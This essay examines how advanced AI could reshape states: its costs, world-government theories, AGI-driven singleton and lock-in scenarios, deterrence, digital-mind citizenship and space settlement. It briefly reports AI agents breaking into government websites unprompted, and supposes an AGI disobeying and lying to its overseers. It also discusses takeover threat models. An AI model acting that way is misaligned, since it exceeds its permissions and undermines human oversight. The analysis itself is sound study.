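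Computing is the most expensive part. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $50 billion at the estimate quoted for the Gulf, which is roughly Estonia's annual GDP. Even Australia, which is rich and has plenty of land and sunlight, has not agreed on how to pay for it. Its inquiry suggested reserving some capacity in commercial data centres for public use. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* argues that this won't be enough and proposes a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators.

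Rules cost much less to make, but their effect depends on how much companies want access to the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about EU regulations. A company willing to leave out a market of 450 million people, even temporarily, would find it easier to leave out a small country such as Tuvalu.

Belli accepts that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, because the industry is too specialised and needs too much capital. He therefore proposes that states aim for agency, interoperability and openness. In practice a government would keep enough expertise to make its own decisions, avoid systems that lock it into one supplier, and use open technology where it can.

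The economist Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, reaches a similar view by looking at costs. She treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and as a kind of insurance. Her example is Britain's F-35 fighters, which the United States cannot switch off remotely but which would slowly degrade if it withheld software updates and spare parts. The question for Britain is how likely that is, how much harm it would do, and what an alternative would cost. If a country thought it had a 2% chance each year of losing access to foreign AI, and that the loss would cost it $10 billion more without an alternative of its own, that alternative would be worth roughly $200 million a year. It would be worth somewhat more if the government were cautious or gained skills from building it.

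Allas also thinks that countries can usually find substitutes, by switching suppliers, using a different method, falling back on older technology or rebuilding an industry from scratch. This is persuasive for everyday AI, since many capable models are free to download and would keep working after a foreign company withdrew. It is less persuasive for the most advanced models and the chips that run them, which come from a handful of companies in a few countries. An older model may translate documents well and still be useless against an enemy with a better one. A poor country can therefore often run its tax office without relying on foreign AI companies, while still depending on them for its defence.

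### Which states would lose power

"Companies replacing states" can mean that companies become more powerful than every government, including their own. It can also mean that a few companies and the state where they are based become more powerful together, while everyone else loses power.

There is little evidence of companies overpowering their home governments. Some forecasters think the American government would seize a leading AI project before it became a rival. By 2025 Bremmer was warning that technology companies and the state were fusing in the United States. Companies could gain great influence inside a government without replacing it. In the early 1770s perhaps a quarter of British MPs owned East India Company shares, which made Parliament slower to restrain the company.

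Examples of companies and their home state weakening other states are much easier to find. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies, mostly American, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that relies on American AI models could lose access to them if either the company or the US government decided to cut it off, and it would have little say in either decision. Smaller states may keep their elections, flags and seats at the United Nations but have to ask permission before they tax a company or use a weapon.

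The East India Company did most of its damage abroad. It never threatened to replace the British state, but it took over Bengal, which had its own ruler, army and tax system. In 1858 Britain began to govern the Company's Indian territories directly.

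## Whether AI could lead to a single world government

If a company and its home government can together weaken other states, a much larger lead in AI might let them dominate every other state, which would create a single world government. Long before anyone connected the question with computers, philosophers and political scientists argued about whether a world government would emerge.

### Kant's warning

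In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorous, competing powers. He feared the alternative, despotism, which brings peace only "on the graveyard of freedom". He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would first crush freedom and then collapse into anarchy. He also expected differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart.

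In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant compared states to people living without law. People escape constant violence by accepting a common authority, and he thought the rational course was for states to do the same, in a republic that would eventually include every nation. But because states did not want this, he settled for a league that would prevent war without ruling its members, though he thought hostility could always break out again.

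Kant's reasoning rests partly on the technology of the eighteenth century, when a letter from London to Calcutta took months. AI that translated every language and monitored every official might let one government rule the world without losing control. A despotic world state might then last, which would make his fear for freedom more serious.

### Extrapolating the number of states

Some researchers have tried to predict when a world government would form by extending past trends. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number of independent political units peaked at about 600,000 around 1000 BC. There are now fewer than 200. He borrowed an idea from ecology, that two species living in the same way in the same place can't coexist for long, and projected that only one unit would remain by about 2300.

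In a simple count of states, Nauru and Russia have equal weight. Taagepera (1997) instead used an "effective number" of states in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, which gives large states more weight. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land. For four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the squares add up to about 0.333, so the effective number is about 3.

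Taagepera measured states on historical maps covering 5,000 years. He found that the effective number of states by area fell from perhaps a million to 24 in 1995, roughly along the curve 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*), where *t* is the year AD. The curve reaches 1, meaning a single state, when *t* is ln(1300)/0.0019, or about 3800. He repeated the calculation by population, then drew curves for both measures that had to reach 1 in the same year. He also reported three earlier projections.

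| Projection | Approximate date of a single world state |
|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | 2200 (even chance) |
| Marano, 1973 | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | 2300 |
| Taagepera, by area | 3800 (even chance) |
| Taagepera, by population | 4300 (even chance) |
| Taagepera, both together | 4000 |

The two-thousand-year spread is one reason for doubt. Another is that the world has become more divided over the last century. Measured by area, the effective number of states reached its lowest point, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. It had risen to 19 by 1990, and the Soviet collapse raised it to 24. That is still close to Taagepera's curve, which allows for tenfold deviations in either direction. The population figures fit much worse. By that measure, the effective number was about 5 around AD 100, in the time of the Roman and Han empires, and again after 1800, but it was 15 in 1995,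 more than twice what his formula gives.

Anyone relying on Carneiro's plain count also has to explain why the number of states has grown since 1945. Taagepera accepted that an extrapolation is not a prediction, and gave a reason why the trend might stop. Many record-breaking empires grew by claiming thinly populated land, such as Siberia or the Canadian Arctic. Hardly any unclaimed land remains, so a larger state can now form only by conquering others or merging with them. It is also risky to assume that today's largest states will last. To reach his date, Naroll assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later.

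Taagepera's finding that states grew in sudden jumps may be his most useful for thinking about AI. Around 600 BC, Persian rulers learned to govern distant provinces through relay stations and governors they could keep under control. The effective number of states, which had never fallen below 8,000, never rose above 1,300 afterwards. If AI made governing at a distance easier to the same degree, the number would fall sixfold, from 24 to about four. But better administration alone would not make people accept foreign rule, and resistance to it is much of the reason the number rose after 1945.

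### Wendt's five stages

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will eventually form. He guessed that this would take less than a century, though his argument does not depend on the date. He relied on two forces. People and groups want others to recognise them as independent and as having rights, and they fight when others refuse. Meanwhile, states with no authority above them keep developing deadlier weapons, which makes these fights harder to bear. Each way of limiting the violence leaves a problem that pushes states to the next stage on the way to a world state.

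| Stage | How states behave | Why the stage does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | They treat each other as enemies without rights | States conquer or exhaust each other |
| Society of states | They respect each other's sovereignty but fight limited wars | War still kills their people, at a rising cost |
| World society | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
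| Collective security | They choose to defend each other | Any state can leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | They obey a common authority on the use of force | Wendt thinks this stage is stable |

Wendt's world state would not need a single army or a president, and countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. He thought something like a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. He answered Kant's worry that a world state would be despotic by arguing that people it refused to treat as equals would keep resisting it, so only a state that recognised everybody could last. He saw the nationalism that broke up the empires as part of the same struggle for equal treatment, since peoples have to be free before they can willingly join a larger union.

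Wendt admitted that the step from collective security to a world state was the hardest to explain, because states that defend each other already seem to have the recognition they want. He argued that recognition is secure only if a common authority can enforce it. He thought great powers were probably the biggest obstacle, since their own strength protects them. But he expected deadly weapons to spread to small states and terrorist groups until even the United States would be safer under common laws.

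In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon rejects Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt is a constructivist, and constructivists hold that people make international politics through their own ideas and choices, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, objects more generally to theories of this kind, including Wendt's, on the grounds that history has no single destination if early events limit which institutions can develop later. Wendt had partly answered this objection in advance by saying that states could take many routes to the same end.

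Wendt's theory is also very hard to refute, because he treats break-ups as preparation for unity and wars as temporary setbacks, and he sets no deadline. Costly wars can also keep states apart, where he expects them to push states together. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which make it safer for them to stay separate. Still, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) cited Wendt's claim as one sign that the subject was returning to mainstream scholarship.

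### From the first AGI to a world government

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictator or an AI system. Some writers, such as Inoue in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, use the word more narrowly to mean one AI, or the organisation controlling it, that holds a monopoly on overwhelming intelligence. Inoue compares this with Aristotle's rule by one person, which can be kingship or tyranny, though the comparison fits a dictator better than a project run by twenty governments.

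Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set out how a singleton might arise by accident. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a short note that it describes as work in progress. The argument runs as follows:

1. If developers can make AGI obey somebody, the first project to build it decides whom.
2. AGI then does the research that improves AI, and this causes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that soon leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
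3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the whole world.
4. Unless others quickly stop the project, it decides what happens next, so it is a world government in effect.

Forethought suggests that such a project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could give its power back, for example by publishing its AI, but this would be its own choice. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative.

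### Whom the AGI would obey

The argument that AI could lead to a single world government assumes that developers can control what they build. OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites without being told to, so developers cannot yet reliably control even systems much weaker than AGI. If an AGI pursued its own goals, a single power might rule the world, but no human government would control it.

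A company's directors might not stay in charge either. Forethought thinks that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the government of its home country starts with far more force and can watch, threaten or take over the company. A 2025 forum post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argues that the American government could do much of this without formally nationalising a company. Officials could start with informal visits, then use existing laws on exports and military technology if the company resisted. The post claims no legal expertise, but the Defense Secretary's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was a step in this direction.

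Such a takeover would change who led the world government, but not whether there was one. It would remove the limits that a state places on a company within its borders, leaving only those that states place on each other.

### How far a lead could grow

The second and third steps depend on how fast AI improves. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and progress slows down if *r* is below 1. Estimates from past research fall on both sides of 1.

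Several bottlenecks could slow progress. AI researchers still need chips to run experiments, and they may have to wait for results. New factories and weapons take time to build. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated that, once AI could fully automate AI research, there was a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' progress in a single year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These estimates rest largely on judgement, because nobody has yet observed such a system.

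Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers have given mixed results. In a controlled trial in 2025 by METR, a group that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. By early 2026 METR saw signs that AI was speeding programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI. So AI had become more useful, but it was still far from doing the research itself.

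The gap between rivals matters as much as the speed of AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model roughly comparable to one that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated around the end of that year that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. At the current pace, a seven-month lead is too small to let one country dominate others. If AI research ran ten times faster, the same lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

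Followers can also steal a trained model, which is a large file of numbers. A copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it. Spies in the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. But a follower that stole an old copy during an intelligence explosion might still be far behind.

*Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Davidson, 2025) argues that a country with advanced AI might also come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anybody. This could happen if growth accelerates. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, with one a year behind. If both economies double every four years, the leader's is always about 1.2 times as large. But a larger economy builds more robots and AI researchers, which could make each doubling take half as long as the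 one before. The first would take four years, the next two, then one, then half a year, and the ratio between the two economies would keep growing.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 7.75 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

On this path, output would become infinite after eight years, so something must slow it down, such as a shortage of energy or materials. A country that had fallen behind could then catch up, unless the leading country had already claimed the remaining resources, perhaps including those in space. Followers can also copy inventions and charge the leader for minerals or machines it needs. Britain, the first country to industrialise, had about 2% of the world's people and produced about 9% of the world's output in 1870, but the American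 economy was larger by 1900.

### Whether a lead is enough to rule

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused, and no world government followed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested at the time that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring one about. American leaders did not try this. They had few bombs at first and no way to govern the countries they might have destroyed. AI could in principle supply the soldiers and administrators they lacked, so this precedent is weaker evidence against an AI-enabled world government than it seems.

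Other states could respond before the lead became decisive. Forethought mentions threats to go to war or to withhold parts of the semiconductor supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. Nuclear weapons are a stronger obstacle, because a project trying to disarm Russia without bloodshed would have to find the country's submarines.

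This route leads to a world government only if developers make AGI obey them, progress accelerates sharply, rivals fail to catch up, and other states don't intervene. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the overall chance would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 41%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to choose between the two figures, but even a 6% chance would be alarming.

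### What Forethought recommends

Forethought's recommendations apply only to the extent that one takes the scenario seriously, and it does not claim that they are best all things considered. It would prefer governments to run the first AGI project, because company boards are not designed to hold political power and a chief executive might learn to ignore them. It would also prefer the project to involve several governments rather than one, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

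An international project would make any world government less likely to be a tyranny, but it would also make a world government more likely. Forethought points out that such a project would have more military power than a single country, fewer enemies, and possibly the whole chip supply chain within its membership. Other states would therefore find it harder to force the project to share.

Forethought proposes giving members fixed, unequal votes. It rejects one vote per person because a country could take control by using AI to multiply its population, either with digital citizens or with children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But Forethought admits that fixed weights go out of date. The United Nations Security Council has had the same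 five permanent members since 1945, and India, now the most populous country, is not one of them.

The arrangement would be temporary, so that people could design something better with AI's help. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The United States held a majority of the votes at first and later accepted a smaller share. But it had no way to rule the other members, whereas the leaders of an AGI project might have one.

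Forethought's most disputable recommendation is to admit only democracies. The organisation argues that the United States would not accept a global democracy, and that insisting on one might lead it to go ahead alone. It also notes that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

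The comparison of gains would also have justified British rule in India. Between the world wars, millions of British voters chose the government that ruled several hundred million Indians. On Forethought's scale, moving from rule by a king to rule by those voters is a far larger gain than giving Indians the vote as well would have been. Indians opposed this rule, and Wendt's theory predicts that people in their position will do so. The excluded group would also be very large. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. Its figure includes India, which holds competitive elections and would dispute the label.

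China and Russia would be outside as well, and both have nuclear weapons. Forethought accepts that the prospect of a world government makes outsiders more likely to steal models, cut corners on safety or attack, so it wants to offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are hard to make credible. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. An AGI project strong enough to rule the world would be even freer to break its promises.

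### Keeping many states through deterrence

Some proposals aim to stop anybody from getting that far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain a decisive lead. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks, escalate to damaging power plants, and in the extreme include bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, and proposed that governments make it stable by agreeing on what would trigger an attack and by keeping data centres away from cities. Such a standoff is closer to Kant's balance of powers than to Wendt's world state.

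Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can see a missile attack, but an intelligence explosion might happen with no visible change to the buildings where it takes place. Developers could also spread the work across many sites, or make progress through better software that needs no new chips. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed about 40,000 people to develop them, and Western governments did not learn the true scale until defectors told them. An AI project could be even harder to detect because it might need far fewer people. A government that suspected its rival but couldn't be sure might attack too early and start a war over an intelligence explosion that wasn't happening.

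The United States and China could also cooperate to keep AGI from everybody else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that they could promise to share the wealth that AGI produces and use their lead in surveillance to catch cheats. It also warns that one of the few people in charge might then seize power. Others want an international agency to inspect AI companies and data centres, like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

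| Arrangement | Who would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One project run by democracies | Member governments, with weighted votes | It could become a world government, and outsiders might attack it |
| Control by the United States and China | Two governments | They might race each other, or dominate everyone else together |
| Threats of sabotage | States able to carry out the threat | Hidden progress, and war by mistake |
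| International inspections | Governments that sign the treaty | Members can cheat, block punishment or leave |

North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. For AI, governments could combine several arrangements, for example by putting the most powerful chips in a few shared sites that every member could inspect and switch off. This would make cheating easier to notice, but the governments that own most of the chips would have to agree to it.

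Threats to sabotage AI data centres would keep the world divided into many states, though only a few states could make such threats credibly. Tuvalu, which can't disable a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, would remain independent, but it would have no say in where the limits on AI were set and no protection if the great powers got them wrong.

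## Permanent institutions, digital citizens and settlement beyond Earth

Deterrence might keep the world divided into many states for a few decades, or one AI project might unite it, but no political order has yet been permanent. Many have ended because the ruler died and the successor wanted something else. In 1969 Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, chose the future king Juan Carlos as his heir and boasted that he had left everything well tied up. He died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain was a democracy with a new constitution. Officials also come to pursue their own aims instead of their ruler's. After 1707 the Mughal emperor's governors in Bengal and elsewhere became independent in all but name. Other orders have ended when rivals invaded, as Spain did in Aztec Mexico, or when subjects revolted, as Russians did in 1917.

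The German constitution of 1949 forbids parliament from ever abolishing democracy or the federal system, but the ban works only while judges, soldiers and voters respect it. AGI could in principle enforce such a rule without depending on any of them.

### How AGI could hold an order in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that people could store a detailed description of their goals without losing any of it and, with enough investment, build AGI-based institutions to pursue those goals faithfully. Such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

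Lock-in usually means that institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined it as a singleton whose values never change. Under the broader 2022 definition, a feature of the world is locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has shrunk a great deal, so a world of many states could be locked in too.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government might make its constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then build police and military machines that obey the AGI. It would keep copies in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that the working copies still had the same goals.

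| Why orders have ended | What AGI might change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and successors differ | A stored AGI keeps the founders' goals | The founders may have described their goals badly |
| Officials drift | The original checks the AI officials | Every copy may have the same flaw |
| Subjects revolt | Machines don't refuse orders | Somebody may seize control of the machines |
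| Rivals invade | One government rules everyone, or defence becomes much easier than attack | Neither may happen |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Inventors eventually run out of major discoveries | The regime has to survive the fastest changes first |

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose a government keeps ten copies of a record, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and engineers replace failed copies every January. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, so the record would almost certainly survive for a billion years. But if a war or a fault in the copies' shared software had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying all ten, the record would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

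Applying old goals to new circumstances is harder. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The two men disagreed about its meaning within four years of writing it. Hamilton proposed a national bank in 1790, and Madison told Congress that the constitution didn't allow one. A single stored AGI would at least give consistent answers, but somebody would have to explain the modern world to it, and an official could influence its answers by choosing what to explain.

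If developers got the AGI's goals slightly wrong, perfect storage would preserve the mistake. Comparing the copies with the original would not reveal it, because the original would have the same mistake.

### Loyal subjects and lasting power

MacAskill thinks a dictator might not need to suppress revolts, because the population could be designed to love its ruler. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose desires their makers could choose, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's desires too. With people, however, this would take generations, and the ruler would have to stay in power in the meantime.

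He also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That would work only if the copies shared a purpose. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copies will if their goals do not refer to whoever holds them. Stalin's copies would work together if he mainly wanted communism to triumph, but if he mainly wanted to be in charge, he would have created thousands of rivals as ruthless as himself.

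A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government could last forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10% in each period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which last about 10,000 years. No past state has lasted nearly that long, but the chance of survival would keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as better forecasting and fewer surprises from new technology, but he doesn't estimate how quickly.

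Some people would welcome more stability. Bostrom and Shulman note that digital societies might run much faster than human ones. If one ran a thousand times faster and had a revolution once per century of its own time, its human neighbours would live through a revolution about every five weeks. They could hardly keep their property or their lives without very stable protections.

The opposite worry, that one generation will bind later ones, is much older. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. If the rulers of 1789 had been able to make their institutions permanent, slavery and hereditary monarchy might still be normal. Bostrom and Shulman recommend making few permanent choices early on and leaving time for reflection. A government that followed this advice would still need enough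 power to stop others from making permanent choices first.

### Freezing today's system of states

AGI could make political orders other than a world government permanent. MacAskill points out that a single country could lock in its constitution, and that two countries could sign a treaty that AGI enforced. Every armed machine in both countries would have to obey the treaty, and each government would need to verify this in the other's machines. If such a treaty had protected Ukraine after 1994, Russia's own army would have refused to take Crimea.

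Bostrom and Shulman call the enforcers "treaty bots" and discuss how governments that distrust each other could accept one. They could build it together and make its workings clear to both, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less skilled government could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, but this fails if the first can't design a good enough bot. The United States and China might manage either method, but Tuvalu could manage neither and would have to trust a bot that somebody else had built.

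A treaty that fixed today's borders would protect small states from conquest, but it could also trap nations in states ruled by others. If the great powers had fixed borders in 1914, they might have prevented the First World War, but they would also have kept Poland, Ireland, India and most of Africa under foreign rule. Wimmer and Feinstein found that nation-states spread when the balance of power shifted towards nationalists, and such a treaty would stop those shifts. It would therefore need rules on when a region may secede, which governments have seldom agreed on.

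Such a treaty would also change what an independent state is, though maps might still show nearly 200 countries. A state whose own soldiers would stop it from leaving the treaty would be more like Texas in the United States than Britain in the European Union, at least on the matters the treaty covered.

### Citizens who can be copied

Lock-in could make the rules about who governs permanent, and AI may also change who the citizens are. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and could be copied. The rest of this section assumes that such minds are possible and that people would have moral obligations to them for their own sake. Many researchers in the field think digital minds are possible, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, and some philosophers think no computer program could be conscious.

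In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen to democracy if digital minds could vote. Human populations take generations to grow, but anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind in moments, and the copy would have adult abilities and opinions from the start. If every mind had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections.

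Suppose a country has ten million voters. Six million support the Blue party and four million support the Green party. A rich Green supporter, who is a digital mind, makes three million copies of herself. Which party wins depends on how the voting rule treats the copies.

| Rule | Blue votes | Green votes | Green share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind has one vote | 6 million | 7 million | 54% |
| Copies share the original's vote | 6 million | 4 million | 40% |
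| Copies may vote after 18 years | 6 million | 4 million now, 7 million later | 40%, then 54% |
| Votes depend on speed, and copies run ten times faster | 6 million | 34 million | 85% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies of a digital mind should share one vote. They test this rule by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could use a machine to turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births or make parents pay a deposit first. So limiting copying need not reflect prejudice against machines.

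Sharing one vote among copies has problems too. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that there is no real difference between the original and the copy, so a hundred clones would each have a hundredth of a vote and perhaps a hundredth of the original's property. Another expects licences for copying to create a large class of unlicensed minds without rights, or an underground that the state suppresses by force. Delaying the copies' votes would hardly help if they were designed to keep their maker's views.

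States could also gain power over other states by adding digital citizens. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has just under a fifth of that population. If it gave citizenship to 400 million digital minds, its share would rise to about 57%, and it could block any such law with the support of any three other members. Fixing each member's votes, as Forethought proposed for an AGI project, would avoid this problem.

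Rules on citizenship would also need to change. Most people get their citizenship from their parents or their place of birth, but a digital mind that a company trained in Ireland, stored in Finland and ran in Texas would have neither in the usual sense. If citizenship depended on where a mind was running, it could emigrate in seconds, and if it depended on who created the mind, a few rich people could found new populations. A state would also have to guard its data cables as carefully as its ports to prevent the pirating of digital minds, which Bostrom and Shulman compare to kidnapping.

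They also see a new motive for conquest. An invader who kills a human population destroys most of what the country produces, but an attacker who hacked a digital population could replace it with loyal minds and keep the computers and their output. If conquest became that profitable, the norm against it might not survive.

Payments to citizens could keep nations together after most people had lost their jobs, but they would be hard to maintain if digital minds became citizens. A state that pays $20,000 a year to each of ten million people spends $200 billion. If 90 million digital minds joined them and the budget stayed the same, everyone would get $2,000. People could not live well on that, though digital minds might. The state would have to limit the copying of digital minds, pay humans more than digital minds, or keep most digital minds out of the nation.

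Shulman and Bostrom observe that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, so a state might defend favouring humans over digital minds in the same way. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that earlier generations used similar reasoning to justify racial supremacy. This defence might also fail to exclude digital minds, since a digital administrator or nurse could be more a part of a community than a human stranger abroad. Renan's conditions for a nation, a shared past and a wish to go on living together, do not explicitly require a human body. Many humans would probably still refuse to accept digital minds as members of their nation.

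Shulman and Bostrom think that humans could safely become a minority if most digital minds supported protections for them, including in the design of later minds. They compare this to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Such protections would be a form of lock-in, and they raise the question of whether the digital minds' consent means anything if somebody engineered it. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that this approach is too conservative, because it tries to extend human rights to beings they may not suit. For example, minds that could merge or share memories might be impossible to count as separate individuals.

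### Cities and clans of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has given the most detailed account of a society of copies. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that engineers will scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems". Ems would do nearly all the work, mostly for wages close to the cost of their hardware, while humans lived comfortably on the margins.

All the ems copied from one person would form a clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. Clans would own property, answer for their members' debts and act together in politics. Most ems would live in a few huge, dense city-states, where shifting coalitions of clans might dominate government. He thinks giving each em one vote would work badly. Weighting votes by how fast each em runs seems feasible to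 him, but officials would have to monitor those speeds closely.

A clan would resemble a nation whose members really did share an ancestor and memories, although it would not need a territory. If clans replaced nations, people would still live under territorial governments, but these would be cities run by coalitions, as medieval Florence was. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, lists possible conflicts between cities, between fast and slow ems, and between rich and poor clans.

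Hanson assumed competitive markets with little regulation. A strong state that restricted copying would prevent much of what he describes, though he thinks this would take global coordination and intrusive surveillance. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that the book tacitly assumes ems are as human as its readers and gives only about 2% of its space to biological people.

Hanson also seems to have been wrong about the order of events. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. By late 2026 AI systems could prove major theorems, while nobody had emulated even a mouse's brain. His reasoning about copying and clans could still apply to other kinds of digital minds, but his forecasts about marriage and religion assume that the minds have human personalities.

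### Government at a distance

The speed of light keeps Hanson's cities compact. Two ems running a thousand times faster than humans could talk naturally in virtual reality only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal between New York and Sydney takes at least a twentieth of a second, which would seem to them like nearly a minute. Ems governing the whole Earth would therefore face communication delays that humans would face only in space.

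Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. No government on Earth could direct events on Mars as they happened, but that alone would not make rule impossible, since Britain governed India despite far longer delays. Sending troops would be a bigger difficulty, because spacecraft take more than half a year to reach Mars and good launch opportunities come about every 26 months. At first, settlers would depend on Earth for machines and medicines, which would give governments on Earth a strong hold over them.

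The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would make humanity less safe. Settlers would live in very different conditions and grow apart from people on Earth, first culturally and eventually biologically. Their worlds would have no common authority, and they could use asteroids as devastating weapons, because the ability to deflect an asteroid from a planet could also be used to cause an impact. Deudney also fears that whoever controlled the space around the Earth could rule everyone below. He would postpone settlement for a long time.

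Distance might also make war less likely. An attacker would gain little from conquering a colony that took half a year to reach, and an asteroid used as a weapon would usually take months or years to arrive, so its target might have time to deflect it. But a government that feared such an attack would have strong reasons to strike first.

It is usually argued that AGI could stop distant settlements from drifting apart, because a ruler would not need to send orders to AI officials who already shared the ruler's goals. However, copies that started with the same goals could still fight each other. If the AGI at another star concluded that the one on Earth had become corrupt, its duty to the constitution might require it to disobey. Getting an explanation from Earth would take more than eight years even from the nearest star, and a corrupt AGI could lie. Even if nothing went wrong, the settlements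 would share laws, but no government could make new decisions for all of them in time.

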